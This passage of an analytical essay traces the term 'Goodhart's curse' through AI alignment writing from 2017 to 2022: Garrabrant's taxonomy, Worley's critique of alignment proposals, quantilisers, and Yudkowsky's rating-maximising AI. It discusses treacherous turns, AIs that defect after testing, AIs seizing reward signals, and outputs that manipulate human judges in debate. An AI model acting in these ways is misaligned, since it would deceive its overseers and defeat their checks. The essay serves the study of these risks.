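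Level 3 involves another agent, whose goal W conflicts with V because both need the same resources. If someone selects for high U, this agent benefits from making high U coincide with high W. In Garrabrant's example, a company wants a working product and rewards programmers for lines of code. A programmer who wants to be paid for slacking off writes a script that generates useless lines. The agent only needs U and W to correlate at the highest values of U, since selection will pick those, so the second mechanism makes the third easier. Garrabrant regards the adversary as the main cause of the original Goodhart's law, with extreme values contributing to a lesser extent.

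He also gives two applications to AI. The first is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it has enough power to take over. Here V is doing what people want forever, U is doing it during training, and W is whatever the AI wants. The second concerns the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every hypothesis a computer could express. A hypothesis might predict well for a while so that its later predictions could be used to manipulate the world.

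The treacherous turn reverses the roles in Yudkowsky's article, where the AI optimises, without malice, for a flawed goal that people gave it. In a treacherous turn, the people training the AI do the optimising, and the AI is one of the candidates they select among. Their search is still neutral, as the definition requires, but the AI they select is not neutral.

In this post, "Goodhart's curse" thus covers luck, unfamiliar extremes and deliberate deception. Only the first is the optimizer's curse, because Smith and Winkler's proof requires unbiased estimates, which a broken correlation or a scheming programmer does not guarantee.

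### Adversarial examples without an adversary

In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Mind repeated the Arbital remark that links the curse to adversarial examples in neural networks. In Garrabrant's scheme, such examples belong mainly with extreme values. Although they are named after attempts to fool a network, an ordinary search for a high output can also find them, without a second agent that has its own W.

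Mind adds that the winner's curse has a variant without measurement error. Choosing the best of n data points amounts to a crude kind of evolution among possible inputs, whereas people usually make adversarial examples by following the network's gradient. Both methods look for an input with a high output, but following the gradient is far more efficient. In the example of the circle, about one random point in 200 million has a U above 4.9, but an optimiser that can move towards higher U gets there in a few steps. The number of options someone has compared can therefore badly understate the optimisation pressure.

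Mind also speculates about a milder kind of wrong target, a friend's utility function. Mind's intuition is that the result of optimising it would turn out better, because friends recognise much the same high-level features and only weight them differently. A small calculation supports this. Suppose a total of 1 is divided between two goods, a and b, and one's own value is a^0.4 × b^0.6, while the friend's is a^0.6 × b^0.4. The friend's favourite division, 0.6 of a and 0.4 of b, is worth 92% of the best possible by one's own measure. If the AI's target omits b altogether, the AI puts everything into a, and one's own value is zero. On this view, much of the problem would be getting an AI to learn the features that people use.

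### Four types, attached to Goodhart's law

In November 2017 Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, offered $5,000, funded by the OpenAI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for new work on alignment published before the end of the year. Garrabrant entered *Goodhart Taxonomy*, published on LessWrong on 30 December, and thanked the organisers for prompting a post he had been putting off. He told them that his earlier post had "one fewer category, no names, fewer examples, nothing about mitigation, and worse presentation", so that they could judge only the new work.

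The list omits the change of name. *Goodhart Taxonomy* opens with Goodhart's 1975 sentence and proposes at least four mechanisms by which proxies fail. It mentions the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse, but not Goodhart's curse. Garrabrant added a note at the top of the old post that calls it deprecated and recommends the new one.

After the deadline he added a summary, crediting readers for examples. It illustrates all four types with basketball.

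| Type | Earlier level | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | 1 | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | The best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse |
| Causal | None | Someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
| Extremal | 2 | The relationship changes when the proxy is extreme | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
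| Adversarial | 3 | Others tie their own goals to the proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

In the causal example, skill is the proxy and height is the goal. In the other three it is the other way round.

Garrabrant kept much of the old post, including the normal model, the circle, the treacherous turn and the universal prior. He dropped the whole numbers and the idle programmer, and added the human taste for sugar as an example of the extremal type. Sugar was associated with good nutrition when it was scarce, but people who can have as much as they like become less healthy.

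The causal type is the real addition. If V causes U, or something else causes both, then observing a high U is good evidence of a high V, but raising U by other means doesn't raise V. Garrabrant had trouble finding realistic examples, since people seldom make the mistake in its naive form, and he could think of no good one for AI. His test for a causal failure is whether it disappears when one picks from existing cases with a high U instead of intervening to raise U. Choosing between algorithms by their test scores avoids this kind of failure, because choosing an algorithm doesn't change how it performs.

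Distinguishing the types is useful in practice because each calls for different mitigation. For regressional failure, Garrabrant recommends taking the option with the highest score and, if possible, finding a proxy that tracks the goal more closely. For extremal failure, he recommends an option with a high score, but not one so high that it leads far from the conditions in which the proxy was learned. For adversarial failure, he has only two suggestions. One is to keep the proxy secret, which he doesn't expect to work against a superintelligence. The other is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything. For example, someone who asks for a plan to reach Mars might get one that builds a superintelligence that reaches Mars and then kills everyone. Asking for the fastest possible trip might exclude that plan, because anything extra would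 slow the trip down. But the fastest trip would probably involve acceleration that no human could survive, so the extremal problem would remain. Garrabrant stresses that this is not a good plan. It does show that more optimisation may help against one type of failure and be fatal with another, which makes a single warning about "Goodhart" hard to act on.

Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart "by far the most benign" type and also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all. Calling it benign is too general. Yudkowsky's ten actions are an example of the optimizer's curse, which the taxonomy classes as regressional, yet the option with the highest estimate is worth about −$17 on average. Garrabrant's advice to take the option with the highest estimate anyway assumes that the error is much the same for every option. One could call the ten actions extremal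 instead, because estimates above $20 nearly always belong to bad actions, but then the optimizer's curse would not be confined to the benign type. Even independent errors don't guarantee safety if extreme errors are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that whether optimising a measure backfires depends critically on the tail of the gap between measure and goal.

The categories describe ways a proxy can fail, and one case can belong to several. A later post, *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, instead classifies failures by which part of a causal diagram the agent has wrong. This scheme treats every failure as a mistake of inference and is more uniform, but it gives less direct guidance on how hard to optimise.

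Christiano and the organisers gave Garrabrant first prize out of more than 40 entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, praised the post for breaking down a widely known law in a new way. Garrabrant commented that a fifth of it had been in his drafts for months and would probably have stayed there without the prize. He had evidently meant to rewrite the three levels before there was a prize, but he didn't explain why he returned to the older name. The simplest guess is that he chose it because readers already knew it.

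### The paper and *Embedded Agency*

David Manheim, who had already written about the difficulties of measurement, worked with Garrabrant to turn the post into a paper, which appeared in March 2018. In a comment under the announcement by Mowshowitz and colleagues, Manheim said he had at first seen confusion about the causal and adversarial types. The paper leaves out his more specific discussion of AI, partly because agreeing on it was difficult and partly because he wanted the paper to be useful beyond AI risk. Its intended subjects include economic regulation and public policy, where "Goodhart's law" was already a familiar phrase.

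Manheim and Garrabrant say that Goodhart's law sometimes refers to using a metric so much that "further optimization is ineffective or harmful". This fits the extremal type well but the regressional type badly. In the normal model, further optimisation is neither ineffective nor harmful, because a wider search always gets a higher V on average. So the paper's general description is a version of the harm claim, but the regressional type by itself supports only overestimation and shortfall.

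The same mismatch appears in a different form in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the theoretical problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on. In a chapter about building a more capable successor that will reliably pursue one's goals, first posted in November 2018 as *Robust Delegation*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe optimisation as amplifying slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. They call this effect Goodhart's law. It is very nearly what Yudkowsky had meant by blowing up errors in a utility function, so his broad warning now appeared under the older name.

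Demski and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart is "more commonly known as the optimizer's curse" and that it seems the easiest type to beat: "just use Bayes!" In their example, Bayes improves the choice as well as the forecast. The goal y has a normal distribution with variance 1, and the proxy x is y plus or minus 10, with even odds. An x of 9 could mean that y is −1 or 19, but 19 is so improbable that y is almost certainly −1. Someone who picks the highest x among ten options and takes it at face value gets an average y of about 1.12 but expects about 10 more than that. Someone who first works out the likely y for each option and picks the highest gets about 1.54, which is essentially the best available.

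"Easiest to beat" doesn't contradict the earlier "hardest to avoid" because they are about different claims. Bayes removes the overestimate but usually not the shortfall. The shortfall nearly vanishes in this example because the unusual noise lets the decision-maker recover almost all the information about y.

Demski and Garrabrant raise two difficulties with the Bayesian calculation. It is often impossible in practice, and it deserves trust only under a "realizability" assumption, roughly that the truth is among the possibilities the prior allows for. They find the second difficulty worse for extremal Goodhart. A good enough prior would solve extremal Goodhart too in principle, but they doubt that any prior can foresee what is wrong with proposals that a search has optimised to look good to that prior. Yudkowsky had made the same objection to Smith and Winkler's remedy under the heading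 of Goodhart's curse. The taxonomy puts the part of his problem that the remedy can fix in one category and much of what makes the remedy unreliable in another.

For the extremal type, Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilisation, a form of mild optimisation that comes with a guarantee. One starts with a trusted distribution of actions whose average error is at most c. Instead of taking the highest-scoring action, one picks at random from the top fraction f. In the worst case all the error lies in that fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. If c is 1, the limit is 10 when choosing from the top 10% and 100 when choosing from the top 1%, so optimising harder weakens the guarantee. The formula provides no way to find a trusted distribution or to know c, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering f may seem to improve results until they suddenly fail.

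They also suggest that the types tend to appear in a certain order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Success at low optimisation pressure is therefore weak evidence of safety at high pressure. Adversarial strategies are especially hard to catch early because they work better if they start after testing is over. A search through a rich enough space will contain some of them even if no outsider introduces them. The order is a rough generalisation, however. In Yudkowsky's example of ten actions, noisy estimates already do harm when the choice is between two good actions and two bad ones.

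One important problem does not fit clearly into the taxonomy. An AI that learns from a reward signal may seize control of the signal, and one that learns from people's preferences may change the people so that they are easier to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant can see this as extremal or causal, but leave open whether it is a fifth type or something else.

### What the new names did to the old one

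The taxonomy let writers specify which failure they meant and notice when someone used evidence for one to argue for another. A proof about unbiased estimates and a story about a treacherous AI could both look like examples of "Goodhart's curse", but they are harder to confuse when the first is labelled "regressional" and the second "adversarial".

The name "regressional Goodhart" also lost some precision. Goodhart's law is about regularities that collapse, but in the normal model the average V at a given score is the same fraction of that score at every score. No regularity collapses, so the law is an odd fit. "Curse" suited this case better because it recalls the winner's curse, in which winning bidders at auctions tend to have overestimated what they bought. Goodhart's law suits the extremal and causal cases, in which a relationship does break down.

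MIRI changed its vocabulary quickly. It announced the three levels of the "curse" in September 2017, but its *2017 in review* (2018) listed clearer thinking about "Goodhart's Law" among that year's progress and cited *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Machine-learning researchers who wanted a reference could now cite the paper, as *Consequences of Misaligned AI* does for its four mechanisms of overoptimisation, without encountering Yudkowsky's term.

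By 2019 "Goodhart's law" covered four types of effect, including the amplification of errors that Yudkowsky had cared about most, and the optimizer's curse had become a synonym for one of them. A writer who still used "Goodhart's curse" could mean the whole family of effects, as Garrabrant had in 2017, or only the regressional type, as Worley came to do. In Worley's sense the curse is almost inescapable, but that is no evidence that optimising harder will end in disaster.

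## Worley's case against alignment proposals and the replies, 2018 to 2020

Yudkowsky and Garrabrant used "Goodhart's curse" to name a danger that alignment researchers would have to deal with. Gordon Worley used it as a premise to argue that most existing proposals for aligning AI would probably fail. He made this argument in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, a preprint he posted in 2018 and revised in August 2019, and in an informal post the same month.

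When Worley announced the preprint, it was under review at a journal. He expected it to be the first of several papers on how philosophy, especially phenomenology (the study of experience from the inside), could help solve alignment. The first version probably already used the term, because Worley consulted both Yudkowsky's article and Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on 3 July 2018, according to his reference list. The only source he consulted as late as August 2019 supports an everyday example of Goodhart's law, so the revision seems to have added illustrations to an existing argument.

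### A premise about machine minds

The paper is about choosing assumptions when nobody knows which are true. Worley expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to end in either great success or existential catastrophe, with little in between. Ignoring a research programme that would have worked wastes an opportunity, while pursuing one that unexpectedly fails could be fatal. Other things being equal, he prefers assumptions that make the fatal mistake less likely.

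He applies this to the question of whether an AGI will have a mind. Researchers who assume it won't can work only on its algorithms and behaviour, but their methods should work just as well if it does have one. Researchers who assume it will can also use philosophical methods to engage with its values and goals, but those methods would fail if it had no mind. Assuming that it won't have a mind therefore looks safer.

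Worley reverses this conclusion using Goodhart's curse alone. People who adjust an AI's algorithm keep the changes that make it look more aligned, and an AI that learns values by watching people keeps whichever model best fits their behaviour. Both methods select for something other than human values, so Worley expects them to "reliably" produce AGI that diverges from those values. If so, researchers must accept the risk of assuming that AGI will have a mind.

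Worley's argument works only if the curse makes failure likely enough to outweigh the original risk and does not affect methods that engage with an AI's mind. The second condition is doubtful, because someone who discusses goals with an AI still has to judge it by its answers, and will tend to keep the version with the most reassuring ones. Worley doesn't explain why that selection would be any safer.

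### From seeking divergence to maximising it

Worley writes that when someone optimises a measure of a target value, the process will "implicitly maximize divergence" of the measure from the target. He cites Yudkowsky, who wrote on Arbital that such a process "seeks out upward divergence". Worley omits the direction of the error, although the optimizer's curse concerns only estimates that are too high. He also claims that the process maximises divergence, whereas Yudkowsky described only a tendency towards it.

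Taken literally, that is wrong, because a search for the highest U = V + D maximises the sum of the true value and the error. In the normal model with equal variances, the option it selects has about 71% of the largest error available and about 71% of the highest true value, so it would be just as fair to say that the search implicitly maximises true value. Worley's wording is nearly right only when the proxy is very poor. If the errors have a hundred times the variance of the true values, the selected option has over 99% of the largest error and only about 10% of the highest true value.

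Worley also restates the curse in terms of success and failure. Attempts to optimise a measure, "however weakly", make people more likely to miss their target. Whether that is true depends on what the target is:

- If the target is the score itself, this is the overestimation claim, and Worley is right.
- If the target is the best option available, optimising helps. With two options in the normal model, a random choice finds the better one half the time, and choosing by score finds it 75% of the time.
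- If the target is any option with a true value above 1, which about one option in six has, optimising helps even more. The highest-scoring of ten options reaches the target 54% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 reaches it 96% of the time.

Worley adds, correctly, that settling for a good enough option doesn't avoid disappointment. In the same model, someone who accepts the first option with a score above 0 is disappointed three times out of four. On average they expect 1.13 and get 0.56, which is still better than the average of 0 they would get by choosing at random.

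### Any choice based on an observation

Worley (2019), in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, directed the argument at particular research programmes. As he describes the usual plan, people build an AI, check whether it is aligned so far, and change it if it isn't. He names several proposals that roughly follow this pattern:

- In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI infers from people's behaviour which goals would explain it, usually so that it can pursue those goals.
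- In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person judges which made the better case.
- HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of that person, who can consult further copies in turn. Researchers hope to train an AI to approximate the result.

Worley objects that each proposal applies optimisation pressure to something observable that isn't exactly what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI optimises the values it has inferred. In debate and HCH, a person selects the AI that appears to do what the person wants. Worley expects that enough pressure will cause alignment to be lost, perhaps without anyone noticing, because everyone is watching the measure. He writes that all these methods will fail, but immediately adds that HCH and debate might avoid this with careful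 design, so he firmly predicts failure only for inverse reinforcement learning and its variants.

Worley doubts that people can optimise the target itself, because they only ever have observations to work from. But that premise is true of every choice anyone makes, so it can't separate good proposals from bad ones. The difference depends on how much damage the gap between observation and target does.

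Noisy estimates don't cause the damage in Worley's most vivid examples. In French-colonial Hanoi, a programme to exterminate rats paid a bounty for each tail, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The rat catchers had goals of their own, which makes this a case of adversarial Goodhart. In the other example, from Worley's childhood, he became obsessed with efficiency at about 11 and worked out how to eat breakfast cereal faster. This saved perhaps a minute of a morning routine that lasted over an hour and included a lot of waiting. After a couple of years he was worse off, because things he used to enjoy had come to feel like work. This happened because his measure left out the enjoyment he was losing, much as the enchanted broom's utility function left out the flood, and not because he overestimated the time he was saving.

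### Regressional Goodhart and the missing premise

Worley identifies Goodhart's curse with regressional Goodhart in both the paper and the post. In the post he writes that Garrabrant and Manheim "renamed" the curse, which isn't quite accurate, because Garrabrant had used the term for three mechanisms in 2017 and only one of them became the regressional type.

Identifying Goodhart's curse with regressional Goodhart lets Worley rely on an effect that occurs wherever a proxy is imperfect. But Garrabrant also called regressional Goodhart by far the most benign type. That description is accurate in the normal model, where a wider search widens the gap between score and true value, as Worley would predict, but also improves the outcome.

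Worley could have derived his catastrophe from extremal or adversarial failure, but he writes in the paper that he needn't be especially concerned with the more general cases. In the post, he says that something other than optimisation may cause the divergence in the other types. Manheim and Garrabrant, whom he cites, present all their types as failures of overoptimisation.

So Worley needs another premise to conclude that Goodhart's curse is both universal and catastrophic. One candidate is that an AI's model of human values will be least reliable about the worst outcomes. Yudkowsky moved towards such a premise when he appealed to the fragility of value, but Worley doesn't supply one.

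### Does optimising beat not optimising?

One commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objected that Worley wrongly treats the optimizer's curse as leaving people who optimise worse off than people who don't. If some options are better than others, optimisers will be disappointed but still do better on average. The commenter also asked what the optimizer's curse adds to Goodhart's law.

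The commenter admitted to making some assumptions about the errors but wasn't sure which, and thought they were fairly weak. Yudkowsky's example of ten actions shows that they are stronger, because choosing the action with the highest estimate does worse there than choosing at random. The objection holds when the errors are similar for every option, but it can fail when they are much larger for the worst options.

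A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on a related problem. If some assessments are much less reliable than others, the option that looks best can predictably be the wrong one. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for half the options and 10 for the other half. Options that score about 2.5 are then worth 0.77 on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 options will score about 30, will almost certainly be one of the unreliable ones, and will be worth only 0.30 on average. That is still better than the 0 expected from a random choice, and searching more options slowly raises it further. For the search to do harm, the unreliable options must also tend to be worse, as they are among the ten actions.

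Another commenter accepted Goodhart's law but couldn't see why the optimizer's curse mattered. If an AI expects a "super duper Utopia" and people get a mere utopia, its forecast was wrong, but its choice may still have been the best one.

Worley replied that people can judge options only through an imperfect measure, so they will consistently pick options that the measure overrates. He thought this error would compound because each choice depends on earlier ones. Since people care about many things, their choices could fail in different ways until everyone was worse off than if they had never started.

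The overestimate alone doesn't imply this. Someone who makes ten separate choices in the normal model, each time taking the highest-scoring of ten options, overestimates by a total of 10.9 but also gains a total of 10.9. For losses to accumulate, earlier choices would have to spoil later options in ways the measure missed. One reader mentioned the economic theory of the second best, which says that if one part of an interconnected system can't be corrected, setting the other parts to their otherwise best values may make the whole worse. That is a reason to fear harm, but it concerns how the parts interact and would apply even if every estimate were exact.

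### An AI that only ranks options

The commenter who had asked about the mere utopia then proposed a thought experiment about a "comparative AGI", which takes a merit function and two choices and predicts which choice is better according to that function. It doesn't predict whether the better choice is wonderful or just less awful than the other. Because it never estimates how good a choice will be, the result can't fall short of its estimate.

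If a shop sold this AI alongside an ordinary one that does estimate how good each choice is, the commenter would have no strong opinion about which to buy. Both would invest the customer's money in the same stocks, give the same advice and, if given the wrong merit function, do the same damage.

Worley conceded that without a measure there is technically no Goodhart's curse. He strongly suspected that something like it would remain, but he knew of no formal proof.

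The overestimation claim does not apply in this example, but the shortfall and harm claims still do. What Smith and Winkler proved is therefore different from what an AI's owner has most reason to fear. An AI can be catastrophically wrong even when the outcome is no worse than it expected, and a disappointing outcome does not mean that it made a mistake.

Worley's suspicion was nevertheless correct, and the ten actions prove it. Choosing the action with the highest estimate uses only the order of the estimates, so an AI that produced the same ranking from the same noisy information would also do worse than one that chose at random, even with the right merit function. The only difference is that it would have no forecast to compare with the result. The commenter had assumed that an AI should always take its top-ranked choice, even if its comparisons are sometimes mistaken. That is sound if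 the AI has properly allowed for how noisy its information is about each option, but not in general.

### Buying apples

A further objection was that Goodhart's curse applies even to buying apples at a grocery store, where the apple that looks best is probably not quite as good as it looks, but nobody expects a catastrophe. Showing that the curse applies to HCH is therefore not enough to justify pessimism about it without also showing that the bias would be large enough to cause a disaster, as it might be for a superintelligence that maximises a noisy estimate of what people want. The commenter added that some designs leave more room for correction than others.

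Worley answered that it depends on how much risk one will tolerate. He expected that superintelligence, in the limit, would exert so much optimisation pressure that any deviation would become a problem. Correction would also take time, and he expected a fast takeoff, in which AI surpasses human ability too quickly for people to intervene. Another commenter suggested that the first superhuman AI might level off far short of unlimited optimisation power, so that mitigating the problem well would be enough. Worley had nothing new to add and deferred to the written arguments of Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*.

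The apple example defeats the argument as Worley stated it. How much an overestimate matters depends on how bad the options can be. A shopper who overestimates an apple ends up, at worst, with a bad apple, while an AI that can act on the whole world could choose something far worse. That is a good reason to worry more about the AI, but it rests on the range of possible outcomes rather than on the curse.

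The speed of takeoff matters because it determines whether people get a chance to fix mistakes. But even with plenty of time, people who correct every fault they can see are also selecting for AIs whose faults they can't see. Fresh, independent tests would catch an AI that had merely been lucky in earlier ones, but not one whose faults were invisible to every test for the same reason.

One participant argued for worrying less about over-optimisation and suggested several ways to limit the damage. An AI could pursue a narrow task, such as putting a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. Or it could make only changes that score better on some of several different measures of human goals and worse on none.

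The second idea helps less when the measures share their errors. Take an action worth −$20 whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. A single estimate makes it look better than doing nothing 42% of the time. With five estimates whose errors are independent, all five do so only 1.3% of the time. But if all five leave out the same thing, their errors move together and the figure stays near 42%.

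### Quantilisers

The same participant thought Worley was too dismissive of mild optimisation, and cited Jessica Taylor's work on quantilisers, its best-known example. A quantiliser picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted base distribution of actions, which could, for example, imitate what a person would do.

Demski and Garrabrant's limit, c/f, holds because a quantiliser makes no action more than 1/f times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If f is one tenth, actions in the top tenth become ten times as likely, and all others become impossible. So if actions drawn from the base distribution cause a certain amount of harm on average, the quantiliser's actions cause at most ten times as much on average, however wrong the scores are.

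Suppose one action in a thousand from the base distribution is a disaster, and disasters have the highest scores. The other actions follow the normal model with equal variances.

| How the quantiliser picks an action | Average true value if it avoids disaster | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all actions | 0 | 0.1% |
| From the top 10% | 1.24 | 1% |
| From the top 1% | 1.91 | 10% |
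| From the top 0.1% | – | 100% |

In his post, Worley doubted that a system without "sufficient optimization" could do better than picking at random. The table shows that it can, as long as the scores contain some information about ordinary actions. A commenter made the same point less formally, saying that someone who helps a bit with writing a post, without trying as hard as they can, doesn't act at random.

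Worley replied that mild optimisation only weakens the bias behind the optimizer's curse. He expected it to help only if it put a finite limit on the deviation however strong the optimisation became. A quantiliser with a fixed f does limit the expected harm. A more intelligent system might rank the actions more accurately or find stranger reasons to prefer one, but it couldn't make any action more than 1/f times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The limit disappears only if someone keeps lowering f to get better results.

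His point about repeated choices is stronger here, since the guarantee covers one choice at a time. If the quantiliser chooses from the top 10% a hundred times, with the same independent risk each time, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, compared with 10% for a hundred random choices from the base distribution.

The guarantee also gives little protection if the base distribution is itself dangerous. Suppose half of a large population of actions resemble Yudkowsky's good ones and half resemble his bad ones. A quantiliser that picks from the top tenth will almost always choose a bad action and lose about $20, while a random choice loses $5 on average. Quantilisation therefore answers Worley's general doubt only if the base distribution is already safe enough.

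The paper was in print by March 2020, when Worley posted a summary of it. He still worried that inverse reinforcement learning, HCH and debate were too risky, but he allowed that further analysis of the same kind might show the worry to be misplaced. He quoted the paper's passage on Goodhart's curse, but in his own words he now wrote of "Goodhart effects" and "Goodharting". These broader terms suited his conclusion better because they include the extremal and adversarial failures that could produce a catastrophe. They also made it harder to present that conclusion as a consequence of the optimizer's curse.

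## Yudkowsky's restatement and Turner's objection, 2021 to 2022

Yudkowsky used his term again in a discussion of debate, one of the proposals that Worley had criticised. In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, a LessWrong post of 15 January, Richard Ngo (2021) called debate probably the most exciting existing direction in safety research. One of his reasons was that people can reason fairly well about difficult subjects, even if human reasoning evolved largely for persuading others and judging their arguments, as he thought plausible. That made him more hopeful that debate could lead a judge to the truth even if the training incentives weren't quite right. In a long comment under the post, Yudkowsky asked how much persuasion a human judge can withstand.

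### An AI that maximises ratings

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that outputs English sentences, and an operator who rates each one from 1 to 100 for how good and useful it seemed. He assumes that the AI optimizes only for the highest rating on its next sentence and can't seize control of the rating button. He thinks getting an AI to work as planned on the inside would be at least 90% of the difficulty in real life, but he wants to know what would go wrong even then. In this example, V is how valid and useful a sentence really is, and U is its rating.

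Yudkowsky answers that people's ability to recognise good arguments is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search". Our ancestors needed some resistance to bad arguments from persuasive rivals, but evolution would have tuned that resistance to the persuaders of the time, not to much stronger ones. He suggests that Twitter may already select for ideas that break people, under far more selection pressure than existed even 1,000 years ago.

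He then restates Goodhart's curse, writing that the highest values of U will be the places where U is furthest above V, "and not just the highest underlying values of V". Taken literally, the first half of this statement has the same fault as Worley's wording, because the option with the highest score usually doesn't have the largest error. He follows it with a more careful worked example, taken from an unfinished piece of writing.

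### The omelet search engine

Someone in the early days of the web wants a good omelet recipe. A computer can't easily judge whether a page has a tasty recipe (V), but it can count how often the word "omelet" appears on the page (U), and the word appears more often on pages about omelets than on pages about dogs. Some of the search results only quote Robespierre on breaking eggs to make an omelet, but a user who scrolls down will find a recipe.

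Yudkowsky first works through the normal model, U = V + D, where U is a page's score, V its true value and D the error. If V and D both have variance 1, a page that scores 3 has an average true value of 1.5 and an average error of 1.5. If the variance of D is 10 instead, a page that scores 11 has an average true value of 1 and an average error of 10, and only about one page in 2,200 would score that high. The best-looking pages are still better than average, but "just not as good as they look."

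Yudkowsky had mentioned this model near the end of his Arbital page as a puzzling exception. Here he starts with it and asks what has to change before a search goes wrong.

Suppose first that errors vary more in some regions than in others. A search for high U tends to end up where U is least reliable, and a wider search is more likely to include such a region. In Garrabrant's terms this is still regressional Goodhart, because the search selects for lucky errors. The highest score will be more inflated, and the true value obtained can also fall. Suppose the engine scores 100 pages without error, and their true values have mean 0 and variance 1. The best page is worth about 2.5. Now add 100 pages with the same spread of true values but errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will almost certainly belong to one of the new pages, which will be worth only about 0.25 on average,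 though that is still better than a page picked at random. The search can do worse than a random choice only if the unreliable regions are also worse, as in Arbital's example of ten actions. Yudkowsky doesn't state that condition here.

He then considers all the pages that could exist. Among existing pages, those that use "omelet" often tend to contain recipes, but among all possible pages, the highest counts belong to those that just repeat the word. This is extremal Goodhart, and it occurs here without noise, since the engine counts correctly. A page of 1,000 words could contain a recipe and use "omelet" 20 times, but to get the highest possible score it would have to use the word 1,000 times, which leaves no room for a recipe.

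At first nobody had written such pages, so the search engine couldn't return them. Once many people were searching for "omelet", spammers had a reason to fill their Viagra pages with the word. The engine still picked the pages with the highest counts, but spammers had changed the pages it was picking from. This is adversarial Goodhart, because the spammers tie a goal of their own to U. It is also causal Goodhart, because adding the word raises the count without adding a recipe. Yudkowsky doesn't separate the two. He offers the story as an abstract account of the fall of AltaVista, an early search engine.

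Computer security has more extreme examples. In a buffer overflow attack, an attacker sends a program an input so long that it spills into neighbouring memory and redirects the program. An overflow that gives the attacker full control might not happen by accident before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker can design one. A Rowhammer attack flips a protected bit in a computer's memory by repeatedly writing to a nearby part of it. Someone who didn't know the trick could read the code and not see why it would work. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the blueprint for an air conditioner to a scholar from the year 1000, who wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature and so wouldn't expect cold air to come out.

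### Does a strong search break the rater?

Yudkowsky concludes that we can be nearly certain, without knowing the method, that a strong enough search for high ratings will "break that brain in ways that we can't even understand". This is an extreme form of the harm claim, and neither the normal model nor unequal noise alone can support it. It depends mainly on extremal Goodhart. The AI searches through possible sentences much as the spammers searched through possible pages, but no spammer is needed because the AI writes the sentences itself.

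The comparison is weak in one respect, because the page with the most omelets can't contain a recipe, but the sentence with the highest rating can be true and useful. Suppose that honest sentences never earn more than 95, and that one possible sentence in a billion manipulates the operator into giving it 100. An AI that considers 1,000 sentences has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a manipulative one. An AI that considers ten billion will almost certainly find one and choose it, although tests of the weaker AI would have shown nothing wrong. Suppose instead that honest sentences can also earn 100, and that a thousand of them do so for every manipulative one. An AI that picks at random among the top-rated sentences it finds will pick an honest one 99.9% of the time, however widely it searches. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that manipulative sentences exist and that a strong search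 could find them, but he says less about why they would outscore all the honest ones.

He also argues that a useful version of this AI must search harder than a person, because its sentences earn higher ratings than a person's. That doesn't follow, because the AI could also earn higher ratings by knowing more. In the normal model with equal variances, a sentence that scores 3 has an average error of 1.5. If a better-informed AI produces sentences with an average true value of 2 instead of 0, a sentence that scores 3 has an average true value of 2.5 and an average error of 0.5.

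The argument therefore makes it plausible that a sufficiently intense search would make a human judge fail, but it doesn't establish how intense the search would have to be. Yudkowsky's prediction applies only if the AI searches "hard enough". An AI that stayed below that threshold could still be very useful, and several people in the thread wanted to know how to keep it there or raise the threshold.

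### Shorter steps and weaker searches

Ngo thought he agreed with the whole argument and took it as a reason to pursue debate. He hoped debate would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. He expected debate to fail eventually, but perhaps only after it had helped researchers find a more scalable solution to alignment. He had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified. The judge also has an easier task in his post than in Yudkowsky's example, because avoiding an existential disaster only requires people to reason well enough to detect catastrophes.

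A commenter called William_S suggested giving the AI less room to manipulate anyone. If the AI could output only single steps of a mathematical proof, and a person checked each step without seeing the earlier ones, William_S wouldn't expect the AI to exploit that person. A long proof can settle a hard question even if no single step is hard. Debate might work on other subjects if researchers could split arguments up in the same way, but William_S didn't know whether they could.

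The checking would have to be extremely reliable, because the AI can choose which steps to submit. If a person wrongly accepts one flawed step in a thousand, an AI that considers 1,000 different flawed steps has a 63% chance of finding at least one that would pass, and one may be enough to reach a false conclusion. Ngo's post discusses a related difficulty. The researcher Beth Barnes had reported that AIs could construct misleading arguments that a judge seemingly couldn't refute without examining every step. Ngo wasn't too discouraged, partly because the test questions were counterintuitive physics problems that sometimes confuse people with doctorates in the subject.

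Another commenter, Ofer, considered using less optimisation. An AI that performed at roughly human level might not search hard enough to break anyone, and many copies of it could still accomplish a lot. But Ofer warned that such an AI could be harder to build than one that simply gets the highest rating, and quoted Yudkowsky's earlier argument that exact imitation is harder than superior performance. It is easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a celebrated 19th-century Go player, than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's.

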